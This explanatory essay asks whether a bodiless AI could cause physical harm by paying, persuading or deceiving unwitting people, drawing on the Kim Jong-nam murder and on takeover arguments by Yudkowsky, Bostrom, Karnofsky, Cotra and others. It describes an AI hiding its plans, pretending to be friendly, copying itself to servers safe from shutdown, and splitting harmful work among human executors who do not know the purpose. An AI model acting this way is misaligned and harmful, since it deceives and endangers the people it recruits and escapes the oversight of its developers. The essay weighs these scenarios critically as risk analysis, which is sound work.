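# People as the Hands of an AI: How Paid, Persuaded or Deceived Humans Could Carry Out Harmful Plans They Do Not Know

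## How a person can carry out a plan without knowing it

An AI system without a robot body can still act on the physical world through people who do what it asks. How much harm this could cause depends on whether the system could get people to carry out a dangerous plan and whether they would need to know what the plan was, and both questions are disputed. Humans have long used one another in this way. The 2017 killing of Kim Jong-nam at Kuala Lumpur airport left an unusually detailed public record of how it may be done.

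### The killing of Kim Jong-nam

Kim, the half-brother of the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un, was waiting for a flight to Macau on 13 February 2017 when a woman came up behind him, clasped her hands over his face and ran off. Security footage also shows a second, blurred figure running from him. Euronews reported in *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018) that the liquid on his face was VX, a banned nerve agent, and that he died within two hours. Police arrested Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, and Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia. Prosecutors also charged four North Korean men, but they had left Malaysia on the morning of the attack. Both women said they thought they were playing a prank for a hidden-camera show.

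According to her lawyer, Aisyah's part began in a nightclub on 5 January, when a taxi driver offered her work on a Japanese prank show. The next morning he introduced her to "James", a North Korean whose real name was Ri Ji U. She watched another woman play pranks outside a shopping mall, then played three herself, and Ri paid her 400 ringgit (about $100), according to Free Malaysia Today's *Jong Nam murder* (2018). The pranks involved sneaking up behind strangers and smearing lotion on their faces. *Murky details emerge in Kim Jong-nam's murder* (Gulf Times) reports 14 pranks in Kuala Lumpur over about five weeks, for $100 to $600 a session, and three more at Phnom Penh airport. In Cambodia, Ri introduced her to a second North Korean, Hong Song-hac.

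Between sessions the men managed her by telephone. In text messages that her lawyer read out, and that Radio Free Asia's court report *Malaysia* reproduced, she asked Ri "Today no job?" and learned that his boss was away. Four days later, when she worried that her acting had been poor, Ri answered, "Not natural." Her lawyer said that on 8 February Hong gave her money for tickets to Macau, where Kim lived, then phoned the same day to cancel the trip. Kim had arrived in Malaysia two days earlier. Radio Free Asia's *Footage Does Not Show Indonesian Attacking Kim Jong Nam* reports the chief police investigator's testimony that she was given no explanation for the cancellation.

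A former colleague rang Huong in December 2016 to ask whether she wanted to act in a "short movie or funny video" for a Korean company, Emirates 24/7 reported from her police statement. The offer was plausible because she had already appeared in two prank videos for a Vietnamese YouTube channel, at about $13 each. In *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says*, BenarNews described footage from Hanoi airport, dated 2 February 2017, in which she runs up to a man in the arrivals hall and apparently touches his face from behind. On the morning of the killing, according to the statement her lawyer read out, a man she knew as Mr. Y coated her hands with an oily liquid. He told her to go for one stocky man, who he said was an "actor" hired by his company, The Malaysian Insight reported. If she believed this, it explained why she had to approach that particular man and gave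 her reason to think the man would not mind.

The prosecution and defence agreed that the North Korean men had recruited and coached the women, but disagreed about what the women knew. The defence argued that the men had used the rehearsals to trick them. In the charge sheet, prosecutors described the same rehearsals as preparation for a "common intention to kill the victim", according to TRT World's *Two women plead not guilty to killing North Korean leader's half-brother*.

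In August 2018, halfway through the trial, Judge Azmi Ariffin refused to acquit the women. *Kim Jong-nam murder* (Stubley, 2018) lists his reasons: there was no hidden television crew, nobody told the target it was a prank, the attack was aimed at the eyes, where the poison would enter faster, and both women hurried to the washrooms afterwards. The hurry to wash is weaker evidence against Aisyah than against Huong. Aisyah's lawyer said that her handlers had given her baby oil for earlier pranks and told her to wash her hands afterwards, as Radio Free Asia also reported. Huong told police that she had used baby cream two days before the killing and had not washed it off. But the Las Vegas Sun reported that Huong went back to the airport two days after the killing, expecting to play another prank, and that police detained her soon afterwards. Her return would be odd if she knew she had poisoned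 a man there.

The physical evidence does not settle the matter either. Experts found traces of VX on both women's clothing, but the chief investigator agreed that the cameras had recorded contact only between Huong and Kim, according to KSL's *Police*. Police could not confirm Aisyah's earlier pranks because they had no video or witnesses. Her lawyer pointed to what she had posted on Facebook after a session on 7 February, when she wrote that she hoped to "gain their trust" and have her contract extended. TRT World quoted the message in *Kim Jong-nam murder suspect 'visited Cambodia for TV pranks'*.

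No court decided what the women knew. In March 2019 prosecutors withdrew the charge against Aisyah after Indonesia's law minister had asked them to reconsider it, "taking into account the good relations between our countries", as The Irish Times reported in *Woman accused of killing North Korean leader’s half brother freed*. The court gave her a discharge that fell short of an acquittal. Huong's lawyers asked for the same, but prosecutors refused. On 1 April she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of causing injury by dangerous means and was sentenced to three years and four months from the date of her arrest, according to BenarNews in a later report, *Malaysia* (2019). With remission, she was released on 3 May. Neither woman testified in her own defence, and the four men never stood trial. North Korea denied any part in the killing. The women's claim that they were deceived is well supported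 in places, but it remains their own account and has to be judged on the evidence above.

### Planner, executor and degrees of knowledge

In cases like this, the planner is whoever knows the whole purpose and gives the instructions, whether a person or an AI system. An executor is a person who carries out an action on the planner's instructions, and an unwitting executor is one who does not know the action's harmful purpose. In Kuala Lumpur, the planner was the four men or someone behind them, and the two women were executors. The trial did not settle whether the women were unwitting.

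Executors can know more or less about the plan they carry out. An executor may know its full purpose, as a hired killer does and as the prosecution said both women did. She may believe in a false purpose, which in this case was the television show. She may suspect that something is wrong and not ask, like a performer who notices that no camera crew ever appears but keeps taking the fee. Or she may not know that her action is part of any plan, like a clerk who sells a plane ticket to a man on the run.

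The planner's task depends on how much the person knows. Someone who knows everything has to be willing, and can report the whole plan to the police. With a false purpose, the planner can use people who would never agree to kill, but has to keep the story believable. On the women's account, this took weeks of rehearsals, regular fees, some coaching and an explanation for the choice of target. An action so routine that nobody asks about it requires no story, but few routine actions hurt anyone by themselves, so the planner would have to find several that do harm only in combination. This is a use of compartmentalisation, the division of work so that each participant knows only their own part.

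An executor who suspects something is harder to classify. She is still unwitting in the sense used here, because suspicion is not knowledge, but she may ask questions, quit, or report what she has seen. She may also prefer not to find out. The distinction between unwitting and knowing is important in criminal law, which uses the term "innocent agent" for a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime and who lacks the guilty knowledge that the crime requires.

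### How people come to act

People who don't know a plan's purpose still need a reason to do their part in it. The simplest reason is payment. A removal firm empties a flat because a customer pays it to, and seldom asks for proof that the customer owns the flat. Persuasion means changing what people believe or do by giving them reasons or appeals, true or false, as when a friend talks someone into giving blood. Deception means causing someone to hold a false belief, here about who is asking or what the action is for. For example, a householder may open the door to a man who falsely claims he has come to read the meter. People also follow authority without much argument, as drivers do when a stranger in a high-visibility jacket holds up a hand to stop them. Others act because they are threatened, like a shop assistant who opens the till for a man with a knife.

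Persuasion and deception are different, though they can overlap. An honest appeal for a flood charity is only persuasion, and a false name on a work order is only deception because it contains no argument. A moving appeal for a charity that does not exist is both. The distinction matters because a person can be hard to argue into something but easy to mislead about it. On the women's account of the Kim case, their handlers paid them, lied to them and used a little of a director's authority, but nobody persuaded them that killing was right or threatened them if they refused.

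Much of this is called social engineering, which means getting people to do something that harms them or others by exploiting trust, authority, urgency or habit. Habit is easy to overlook. By 13 February Aisyah had, if her account is right, done much the same thing about seventeen times in airports, hotels and shopping malls, and nobody had come to harm. Any unease she may have felt at the first mall had had more than a month to fade. A planner can more easily get someone to do a strange and dangerous thing by making the strange part ordinary first.

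### An AI system as the planner

A planner does not have to be human. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as email, a browser or a payment account, could also fill the role. A criminal might have set the agent's goal, or the agent might be a misaligned AI, which pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The source of the harmful goal differs between these cases, but the executor might see no difference. A chatbot can also lead a user into harm without a plan by giving false or reckless advice, in which case there is an action and a victim but no planner.

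The language models behind chatbots produce text, and the software around a model can use that text to get people to act. With an email or messaging account, the system can write to strangers and read their replies. Speech software can read its words aloud over the phone and transcribe what the other person says. Through a browser, the system can post a job on a task marketplace, a website where a requester pays strangers for single jobs. With access to a payment account, it can pay the worker who sends back a photograph of the finished work. The worker sees a username, a job description and a fee, which is roughly what any online client would show. Many people already work for clients they have never met, so they may not find it strange that they never see this one.

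In the Kuala Lumpur case, the recruiters did some of their managing by text and phone. Aisyah asked for work and received criticism of her acting by text message, and learned from a telephone call that a trip was off. But the recruiters met both women in person, Aisyah learned the prank by watching someone else play it, and Mr. Y put the liquid on Huong's hands himself. A planner limited to text and a synthetic voice would need another person for at least that last step, which would add one more person who might ask what the liquid was. The case is better evidence that someone can unknowingly take part in a killing than that a planner could arrange one entirely from a distance.

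People draw different conclusions from facts like these. Some think an AI system could do grave physical harm without a body, because it could pay, persuade or deceive enough people to do the physical work. Others think the need for people is a safeguard, because people ask questions, botch jobs, refuse and go to the police. A third group thinks both views distract from the more immediate danger of chatbots that mislead their own users and criminals who use AI tools.

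Much of the disagreement is about questions that evidence can at least partly answer. One is how often people obey a stranger on the telephone, or a machine, once the instructions become odd. The usual measure is the compliance rate, the share of people asked who do what they are asked. Another is whether AI systems can get people to act, which is harder than changing their answers on a survey. A third is whether a harmful plan can be split into parts that look harmless to each person performing one, and still work when the parts are combined. There is now some record of what AI agents have done when a task needed a person to act for them. Views also differ on whether a marketplace, a bank, an AI developer or the executor would notice in time to stop the plan.

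## The case that an AI needs no body of its own

The argument that an AI system could do grave physical harm through other people's hands is about twenty years old. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made it in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter for an Oxford collection on global catastrophes that was drafted by August 2006. He imagines a system that suddenly becomes much smarter than any human and designs a dangerous new technology. It can order most of what it needs online, but one step of laboratory work requires a person. The system finds at least one person on the internet and gets them to do that step through payment, blackmail or a cover story. The helper is one item in a short list, and most of the difficulty in the scenario is scientific.

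The philosopher Nick Bostrom placed the idea in a fuller scenario in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A superintelligence is a system whose abilities far exceed those of any human. Bostrom listed "superpowers" it might have, including hacking, making money and manipulating people. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he calls an ability a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. The takeover he sketches includes a phase of covert preparation, in which the system makes a long-term plan, pretends to be friendly and escapes human control if it has to. Human helpers are only one means it could use. Productivity Readers' *Superintelligence* (2020), a blogger's notes on the same chapter, also lists hijacking military robots, hacking for money and persuading whole countries to take a course of action.

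In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that even AI systems of roughly human ability could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that because AI systems have mastered language, they may soon manipulate people better than social media algorithms do. He added that a system with no robotic body could "wreak havoc" that way.

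Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. They argue that the builders of superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, threatening humanity's survival, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025). In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?*, part of the book's online supplement, they write that a system able to reach users or the internet could get help by paying, blackmailing or tricking people, or just by asking. They compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. The comparison shows that a planner can direct physical acts from a place it cannot leave. But a jailed boss usually built his organisation before his arrest, and his men know who he is and what he can do to them. An AI system writing to strangers would start with no organisation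 and no reputation among them.

### The argument as premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. An AI system can deliver instructions to people through digital channels.
2. Enough of the people it approaches will do what it asks.
3. It can divide the work so that no executor sees the harm.
4. Nobody joins the parts together in time to stop the plan.
5. The system has money, identities to act under, and persistence, meaning that it keeps running and keeps hold of the plan for as long as the plan takes.

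If all five hold, an AI system could do grave physical harm without a body and without any executor knowing the plan. If one fails, the conclusion no longer follows. For example, willing and unsuspecting executors are of no use if a supplier compares two odd orders and calls the police. Even a perfectly divided plan stops if the developer switches the system off partway through, because the executors receive no further instructions.

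Each of the five premises may look likely even if all five are unlikely to be true together. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of all five being true would be about 33% (0.8⁵). The 80% figure is illustrative, since nobody has measured these chances, and they would differ a great deal between a small plan and a large one.

Of the five, instructions over a digital channel are the easiest to defend. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a system with internet access can do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. Karnofsky assumes the same ability at the start.

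These sources support the premise about compliance less well. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario assumes that a suitable person exists. Bostrom defines the system as better at manipulating people than the rest of civilisation combined, which more or less guarantees compliance by definition and leaves open whether anyone could build such a system. Karnofsky lists manipulation, deception, threats and genuine promises as ways of winning human allies, but doesn't estimate how often any of them would work. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users, large numbers of those users demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's researchers. They argue that if a model could win that much loyalty without trying, a smart system that was trying could do far more. That is a reasonable inference about attachment, but it is weak evidence that people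 would do an unexplained job in a laboratory, because the users were asking a company to restore a product they liked, which was legal and required almost nothing of them.

Bengio has the most developed comparison for the division of work, though he uses it mainly to explain how an organisation's goals can go wrong. He describes companies as a kind of artificial intelligence whose parts are people, most of whom may not always see the overall effect of the company's behaviour. He asks the reader to imagine AI systems that are like companies but smarter, and that can act without people or "without humans understanding how their actions could contribute to a nefarious outcome". The comparison is partly apt, since a clerk in a polluting firm may never see the river it pollutes. But a firm has managers who see more of the work, and it rarely has to hide what it makes. At one point, Karnofsky describes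 AI systems working with "unwitting, or allied" humans to manufacture robots with hidden back doors, but he does not explain how the systems would keep the engineers from finding the back doors.

Karnofsky says more about why nobody would stop the plan in time. He expects some warning signs, but he compares the situation to civil wars and revolutions, in which people quickly start fighting once they see a chance to win together. Until then the AI systems would mostly behave well. Their property would officially belong to human allies, and their activity might look like a few people renting servers to trade on financial markets. The authorities could plausibly overlook a good deal of this. The argument is weaker for the period after the first physical steps, when suppliers, neighbours and the executors themselves have something to notice.

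Karnofsky's essay gives the most space to money, identities and persistence. AI systems could earn money by trading or developing valuable technology, he writes, and could rent computing power through an ally or by posing as an ordinary customer, since nobody has to appear in person to rent a server. Persistence is harder, because people can unplug servers once they see what is running on them. In his scenario, the systems therefore look for an "AI headquarters", property where they can run safe from shutdown. He works this out in an appendix that he calls necessarily speculative and asks readers to treat as a set of examples.

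### A few helpers or a great many

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, the philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini name two ways in which AI systems might gain power. "Supercapability" means being extremely good at the tasks that help in gaining it. "Supernumerosity" means that capable systems, because software is easy to copy, could gain power by working together in large numbers. The no-body argument therefore has two versions, one based on skill and the other on numbers. They add that people might hand power over, as when an army gives an AI system control of its drones, and in that case the lack of a body is no longer an obstacle.

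In the version built on skill, one far more capable system does nearly everything itself and needs people only for the few physical steps. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario is one example. Another is the 2025 supplement's suggestion that a superintelligence might need no more than "a couple of assistants with access to a biolab". With so few people needed, the average person's willingness hardly matters. If one person in a hundred would say yes, and people decide independently, the chance of at least one yes among *n* people is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 300 people.

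The same calculation works against the planner. If one person in a hundred would report the approach to somebody who then acted on it, 300 approaches would also carry a 95% chance of a damaging report. The system would have to be good at picking people who are likely to agree and unlikely to talk, and at making the request look dull. It would also have to design a plan that needs only a small, ordinary-looking act by one or two people, and get it right with little chance to experiment. A system with these abilities would not need a large workforce. If no system ever has them, this version fails, however many people would do odd jobs for a stranger.

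Karnofsky's version starts from a system that can do roughly the same intellectual work as a person at a computer. He takes his numbers from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimated how much computing it would take to train and run such a system. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years of running time. So whoever trained the system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for a year. The copies would number over a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The result depends heavily on the two inputs, and Karnofsky presents it as a simplified example.

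He also addresses the case where people restrict human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers. A single system could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit a few human allies, earn money and rent more machines, until the allies were running a very large number of copies. Because the AI would start with only a few copies, the plan would depend on the security of the first servers and the loyalty of the first allies.

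Running many copies would help an AI manage people. In the Kuala Lumpur case, several men spent weeks recruiting, paying and reassuring two women. An AI with hundreds of millions of copies could assign each executor a patient manager that was available at all hours and remembered every earlier conversation. The copies would not need unusual charm, because they could try many approaches and drop the ones that failed. They could also give each person a smaller and duller job.

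But copying a planner does not reduce the number of humans who have to comply and keep quiet, and a plan that uses thousands of people gives each of them a chance to ask a question. In Karnofsky's account, much of their help would pass for ordinary business, because he expects companies to be using AI systems throughout the economy already. He also relies on a premise missing from the list above, that the systems cooperate with one another against people. He openly assumes this at the start for the sake of argument. If some of the copies refused or reported the others, the large number of copies would help the defenders.

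### People who know whom they are helping

Some helpers in these accounts know they are helping an AI. Karnofsky imagines AI systems telling people that AIs will probably end up in charge and will treat their friends better. He also imagines them threatening political leaders or the heads of AI companies, who could give the AI systems access to more than a hired worker could. Other people might help for money, out of affection for a particular chatbot, or because they believed that AI systems ought to replace humans.

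Some influential people do hold that last belief. Yudkowsky and Soares collect examples in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, including a conversation between Elon Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page that The New York Times reported. Page said that many kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that in that case humanity was doomed. Holding such a view is very different from helping an AI system hurt anyone, and nothing in the exchange suggests that Page would do so. But it does show that an AI system looking for sympathisers could appeal to a belief some people already hold.

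If a helper knows the plan, the third premise is no longer needed, because the planner does not have to hide the harm from them. A knowing helper can also do things that a stranger hired for an afternoon cannot, such as sign a lease, use their own judgement when something goes wrong, or recruit others. But the second premise becomes much harder to meet, since few people would agree to a plan they knew was meant to kill people.

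The argument mostly leaves out a middle case, in which someone knows that the client is an AI system but not what it is planning. For example, a man might rent a server for a chatbot because he thinks its developer is mistreating it. If the server is then used in an attack he knew nothing about, he is still an unwitting executor. People with this kind of sympathy seem easier to find than people willing to kill, and the AI would need to deceive them only about its intentions.

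Bengio also considers the case where the harmful goal comes from a human instead of the AI. He thinks the shortest route to a dangerous AI system is for a person with the necessary skills to build one in order to destroy humanity or part of it. That person might also do the physical work, which would make it less important whether an AI needs a body. The system could still multiply what one angry person can do by finding others to help who do not know what they are part of.

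### Until robots are good enough

People who think an AI needs no body of its own usually think it would need human help only for a time. Yudkowsky and Soares write that today's robots seem limited more by software than by hardware, so a sufficiently smart system could take over robot bodies by hacking or social engineering. AI companies might also put AI systems in charge of whole fleets of robots without any trickery. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the longer it takes to build very capable AI, the more robots there will be to take over.

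In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimated in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence when AI systems could stop depending on people. She defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the machines, factories and power plants that support them, that could go on copying itself if every human suddenly died. AI systems that killed everyone before reaching that point would destroy themselves too. They might reach it partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked. Cotra thought self-sufficiency was possible within five years and more likely than not within ten. She also thought AI systems might take over the world and keep control of it while people still did the essential physical work.

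The journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees with Cotra about the timing. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he put the chance of AI self-sufficiency within 20 years below 10%, with a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never comes. He argued that robot hands are far worse than human ones at picking things up without crushing them, and that a robot that goes back to the factory every week is too expensive to use. He had once written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company he visited had grown, but its robots still weren't everywhere. Making computer chips also depends on the knowledge of thousands of specialists, much of which has never appeared in a textbook. Cotra replied that companies have good reason to train AI systems on that knowledge, and that the robots' brains are probably a bigger problem than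 their bodies.

They also disagreed about how many people AI systems would need until robots could do everything. Cotra described a population of AI systems sustained by a thousand unskilled workers who wear cameras and earpieces and go where the system sends them. Lee agreed in principle and expected this to become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything. But he thought it would take tens of millions of people, because small jobs that only a person can do are scattered all over the world, such as at a particular mine in Chile. He also thought, or at least hoped, that people would not put up with it. Cotra also guessed that tens of millions would be needed at present. She wants researchers to track the figure, because once it falls to thousands or hundreds, "a small number of coerced people or willing defectors" could be enough.

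These figures concern the people needed to keep AI systems running indefinitely, and causing a disaster could take far fewer. An AI that did not need to survive its own plan, perhaps because a human had given it a purely destructive goal, would not need to keep the mines and chip factories running. So even if Lee is right and full automation is half a century away, that is a much stronger reason to doubt that an AI could replace humanity than to doubt that it could do serious harm with a few helpers.

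### Stories as evidence

A common objection is that these scenarios are stories. Yudkowsky and Soares partly agree. They write in *Resources for Part II* that the extinction scenario in their book is not a prediction, and they concede that a path can become very unlikely after only a few choices, even if each one looks plausible. But they argue that the outcome can be easier to predict than the route, because many routes lead to the same place. For example, an amateur playing a chess champion can expect to lose without knowing which move will decide the game.

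The reply is sound if the routes are independent. Ten independent plans with a 5% chance each would give about a 40% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But if all ten also depend on one condition that has a 20% chance of being true, the total cannot exceed 20%, however many such plans are added. Paying a stranger, blackmailing an official and charming a lonely user all depend on an AI system that can handle people well and go unnoticed while it does so. Hacking robots would be a more independent route, but it requires enough capable robots to hack. The chess comparison similarly depends on the AI system being the champion, and critics doubt that greater intelligence gives anyone that kind of control over other people. Lawfare's review of the book says that Yudkowsky and Soares have not settled, and perhaps cannot settle, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

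## The case that people are an obstacle and a safeguard

If an AI system has to work through people, those people may stop it. Sceptics have built several arguments on this. Two of them, about who would keep an AI running and how hard it is to kill everybody, concern human extinction and have little bearing on an attack that kills a few thousand people. If the others are right, smaller disasters are less likely too.

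### An unwilling cat

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made this case in *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, a talk in Zagreb in October 2016. He asked his audience to imagine the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move, trying to get his cat into a carrier. Even if Hawking devoted his career to studying cats, the cat would stay out if it did not want to go in. Cegłowski said an AI system on a server would start in much the same position, because it would have to talk to people to achieve its goals. If it were far more intelligent than people, it might be no better at thinking like a human than humans are at thinking like a cat.

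Cegłowski then argued that Albert Einstein, whom he described as burly, might get his own cat into the carrier, but only by force, and his intelligence would not help. His last example was the Australian army's campaign against emus in the 1930s. The soldiers had trucks and machine guns, but the birds scattered and the army lost. He argued that even organised groups with better technology can fail to control less intelligent creatures.

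MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) answers that an AI system that needed its cat in a carrier could hire someone through TaskRabbit. People are also easier than cats to influence with words alone, because they act on abstract ideas and respond to offers and threats. In reply to the emu example, MIRI pointed out that repeated encounters favour whichever side adapts faster. Humans once fought rats with clubs and cats, for instance, and now use traps, poison and birth control.

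The reply that Hawking could hire someone points to a weakness in the example, which is that he has only one cat. A planner can try someone else when the first person refuses, although anyone who refuses might report the request. An AI system would also probably find humans easier to read than humans find cats, since language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. But MIRI's example is an easy one, because anyone can see what putting a cat in a carrier involves and few people would object to doing it. An AI system that could buy ordinary help might still be unable to get a stranger to do something alarming.

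Cegłowski's argument is stronger when a plan depends on a particular person. A missile-warning post may have one officer in charge at a given hour, and a supplier may have one manager who approves unusual orders. If that person is stubborn, the planner cannot pick someone more agreeable. His cat example is therefore a fair reason to doubt plans that need a few specific people, whatever the size of the harm, but not plans that could use almost anyone.

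### How gullible people are

In the same talk, Cegłowski recalled driving home through the Vermont forest in his twenties, listening to a late-night radio host interview conspiracy theorists. Some nights he pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. He told the story to explain why he distrusts clever arguments about AI, but it also shows that strangers on the radio could persuade him, which is in tension with his example of the cat.

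The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier thinks such episodes give a misleading picture of people in general. He argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that evolution works against gullibility, and that people have mental mechanisms for deciding how much weight to give what they hear. A New York Journal of Books review highlights his claim that influencing people "isn't too easy, but too hard". He uses the term "open vigilance" for the way people use cues to guard against harmful beliefs but stay open enough to change their minds when the evidence is good. In *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, his summary of the book, he treats false confessions, wild rumours and quack medicine as bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well.

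If Mercier is right, a planner that writes to strangers will mostly meet people who wonder who is asking and why. That would hinder a small plot as much as a large one. But in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, a blogger accepts Mercier's claim that people evaluate messages and protect themselves, while doubting his further claim that this makes deception rare or unsuccessful. Deception can be common even when most people are careful, if deceivers can approach enough of them.

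Open vigilance also seems better suited to some requests than to others, because it guards listeners against beliefs that would harm the listeners themselves. A courier who believes a false description of a parcel still gets his fee and loses nothing unless he is arrested, while the person at risk is someone he will never meet. A routine delivery also gives him few signs that anything is wrong. A planner who chose dull requests, and people used to doing them, would need those people to be only slightly gullible.

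Mercier's own evidence suggests another way for the planner to influence people. In the interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he says dozens and perhaps hundreds of experiments show that people who hear a good argument, or one from an authority they trust, nearly always move at least a little in the expected direction. He considers this sensible, and it usually is, but it also lets someone exploit sensible people by inventing a good reason or using a trusted company's name. The obedience studies address how far people would keep following such a person as the instructions grew stranger.

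Readers of Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, debated the same problem in the comments on an essay about AI takeover. One doubted that humans are a safe "air gap", the physical separation that keeps a computer off any network, citing religion, the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 and Pizzagate, a false story about child abuse at a Washington pizzeria. Another replied that true believers make up most of such movements and that the social experience holds them together, and asked whether software could start one from scratch. Mercier's argument is strongest for such movements, which need people to adopt an odd belief and keep it, and less strong for an unwitting executor, who only has to accept an ordinary belief for a few hours.

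### Who would keep the power on

Lee's essay argued mainly that an AI system would begin without control of manpower, infrastructure or natural resources. Few if any robots, he wrote, could fix an overhead power line, drive a delivery truck or replace a failing server. An AI that killed or disabled the people who do this work would soon lose its electricity and spare parts. Lee was already arguing against takeover stories in 2014, when Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* described five reasons he gave in Vox, beginning with the claim that genuine intelligence takes more than raw computing power.

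The problem is worse because chip makers have knowledge that isn't written down, a point Lee raised in his debate with Ajeya Cotra. He thought that if everyone in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. An AI system that had killed everyone would have to restart it without human help.

Cotra and Lee also discussed whether AI systems could become self-sufficient without ordinary robots. Cotra thinks very capable systems might direct people and robots in laboratory research until they had small, self-replicating, partly biological machines, which would avoid the slow work of building better robots. Lee agreed that enough smart AI would probably find a way, but thought it might require a different kind of technology and take decades. Nobody has built such machines, so a plan that depended on inventing them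 would be very uncertain.

An AI planner that needs human workers has simpler options, such as waiting until robots improve or leaving people alive and at work. Workers can restrain an AI system by stopping work, but only if they know there is a reason to stop. An electrician who repairs a power line to a data centre cannot see what the computers inside are doing, and the same line may supply a hospital.

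None of this would prevent a smaller disaster, because nearly all the world's electricians would still go to work the day after an attack that killed ten thousand people.

### What it would take to kill everyone

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a May 2025 report from the American research organisation RAND, examined whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he explains that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then looked for one. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They considered nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

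The nuclear scenario was judged the least likely to cause human extinction. Vermeer writes that even if an AI system launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, people are too numerous and too scattered for the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter to kill everyone. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team found "no plausible way" for AI to overcome the existing constraints.

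The team was less sure about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To cause extinction, an AI system would therefore have to target communities that had cut themselves off from the rest of the world. The researchers could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but they could not rule it out.

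The only method they called a true extinction threat was heating the planet with gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. They acknowledged that it might disprove their hypothesis, but they could not say what part AI would play in it.

The team concluded that in all three cases an AI system would need four things: the objective of causing extinction, the ability to work through the physical systems that create the threat, the ability to persuade or deceive people into acting for it while it avoided detection, and the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if the system lacked any of these.

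Handling people looks hardest in the heating scenario. Vermeer estimates that it would take a few hundred million tonnes of gas, which is less than the plastic that humans make in a year but would still require its own industry. The AI system would have to hide that industry's purpose from plant operators, drivers, customers and international monitors for as long as production lasted. A plan that needed only a few helpers would not face a problem on this scale.

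The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on threats to humanity's survival, objected to the choice of question. In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), it argued that those who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01% of the country's nine million people. An AI system that took control in this way could kill the survivors later, by any method and at any pace. It might also hack banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people for whatever it needed.

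The organisation also complained that RAND's disease scenario depended on generally capable robots when hired people could do the work. This criticism seems unfair, because the passage The Sociable reproduces allows for either robots or human assistance.

The Dutch example has a larger gap, because a German army was already inside the country when the bombs fell, and the Dutch surrendered to soldiers who could occupy their cities. An AI system with no body would first have to get such an army, and whether it could is the point in dispute. One commenter on the reply also thought it unfairly changed the question, since RAND had deliberately limited itself to extinction.

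Still, most of the obstacles RAND identified shrink or disappear when the aim is less than extinction. An AI that wanted to kill thousands would need some access to the physical means, and people who helped without noticing what they were helping with, but it would not need the objective of killing everyone or the ability to run a world without people. RAND's findings are therefore little comfort about smaller disasters, and Vermeer says that a nuclear war started by AI would be cataclysmic. He is also less dismissive of extinction than his critics suggest, since he thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

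### Permits, suspicious workers and slow adoption

Other sceptics focus less on an AI system's abilities than on the society around it. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but which they still count as normal technologies. They consider superintelligence, as people usually picture it, an incoherent idea, and they recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk. Aalborg University, which teaches the essay in a course on AI policy, summarises its position as gradual change over decades, with existing institutions sufficient to keep humans in control.

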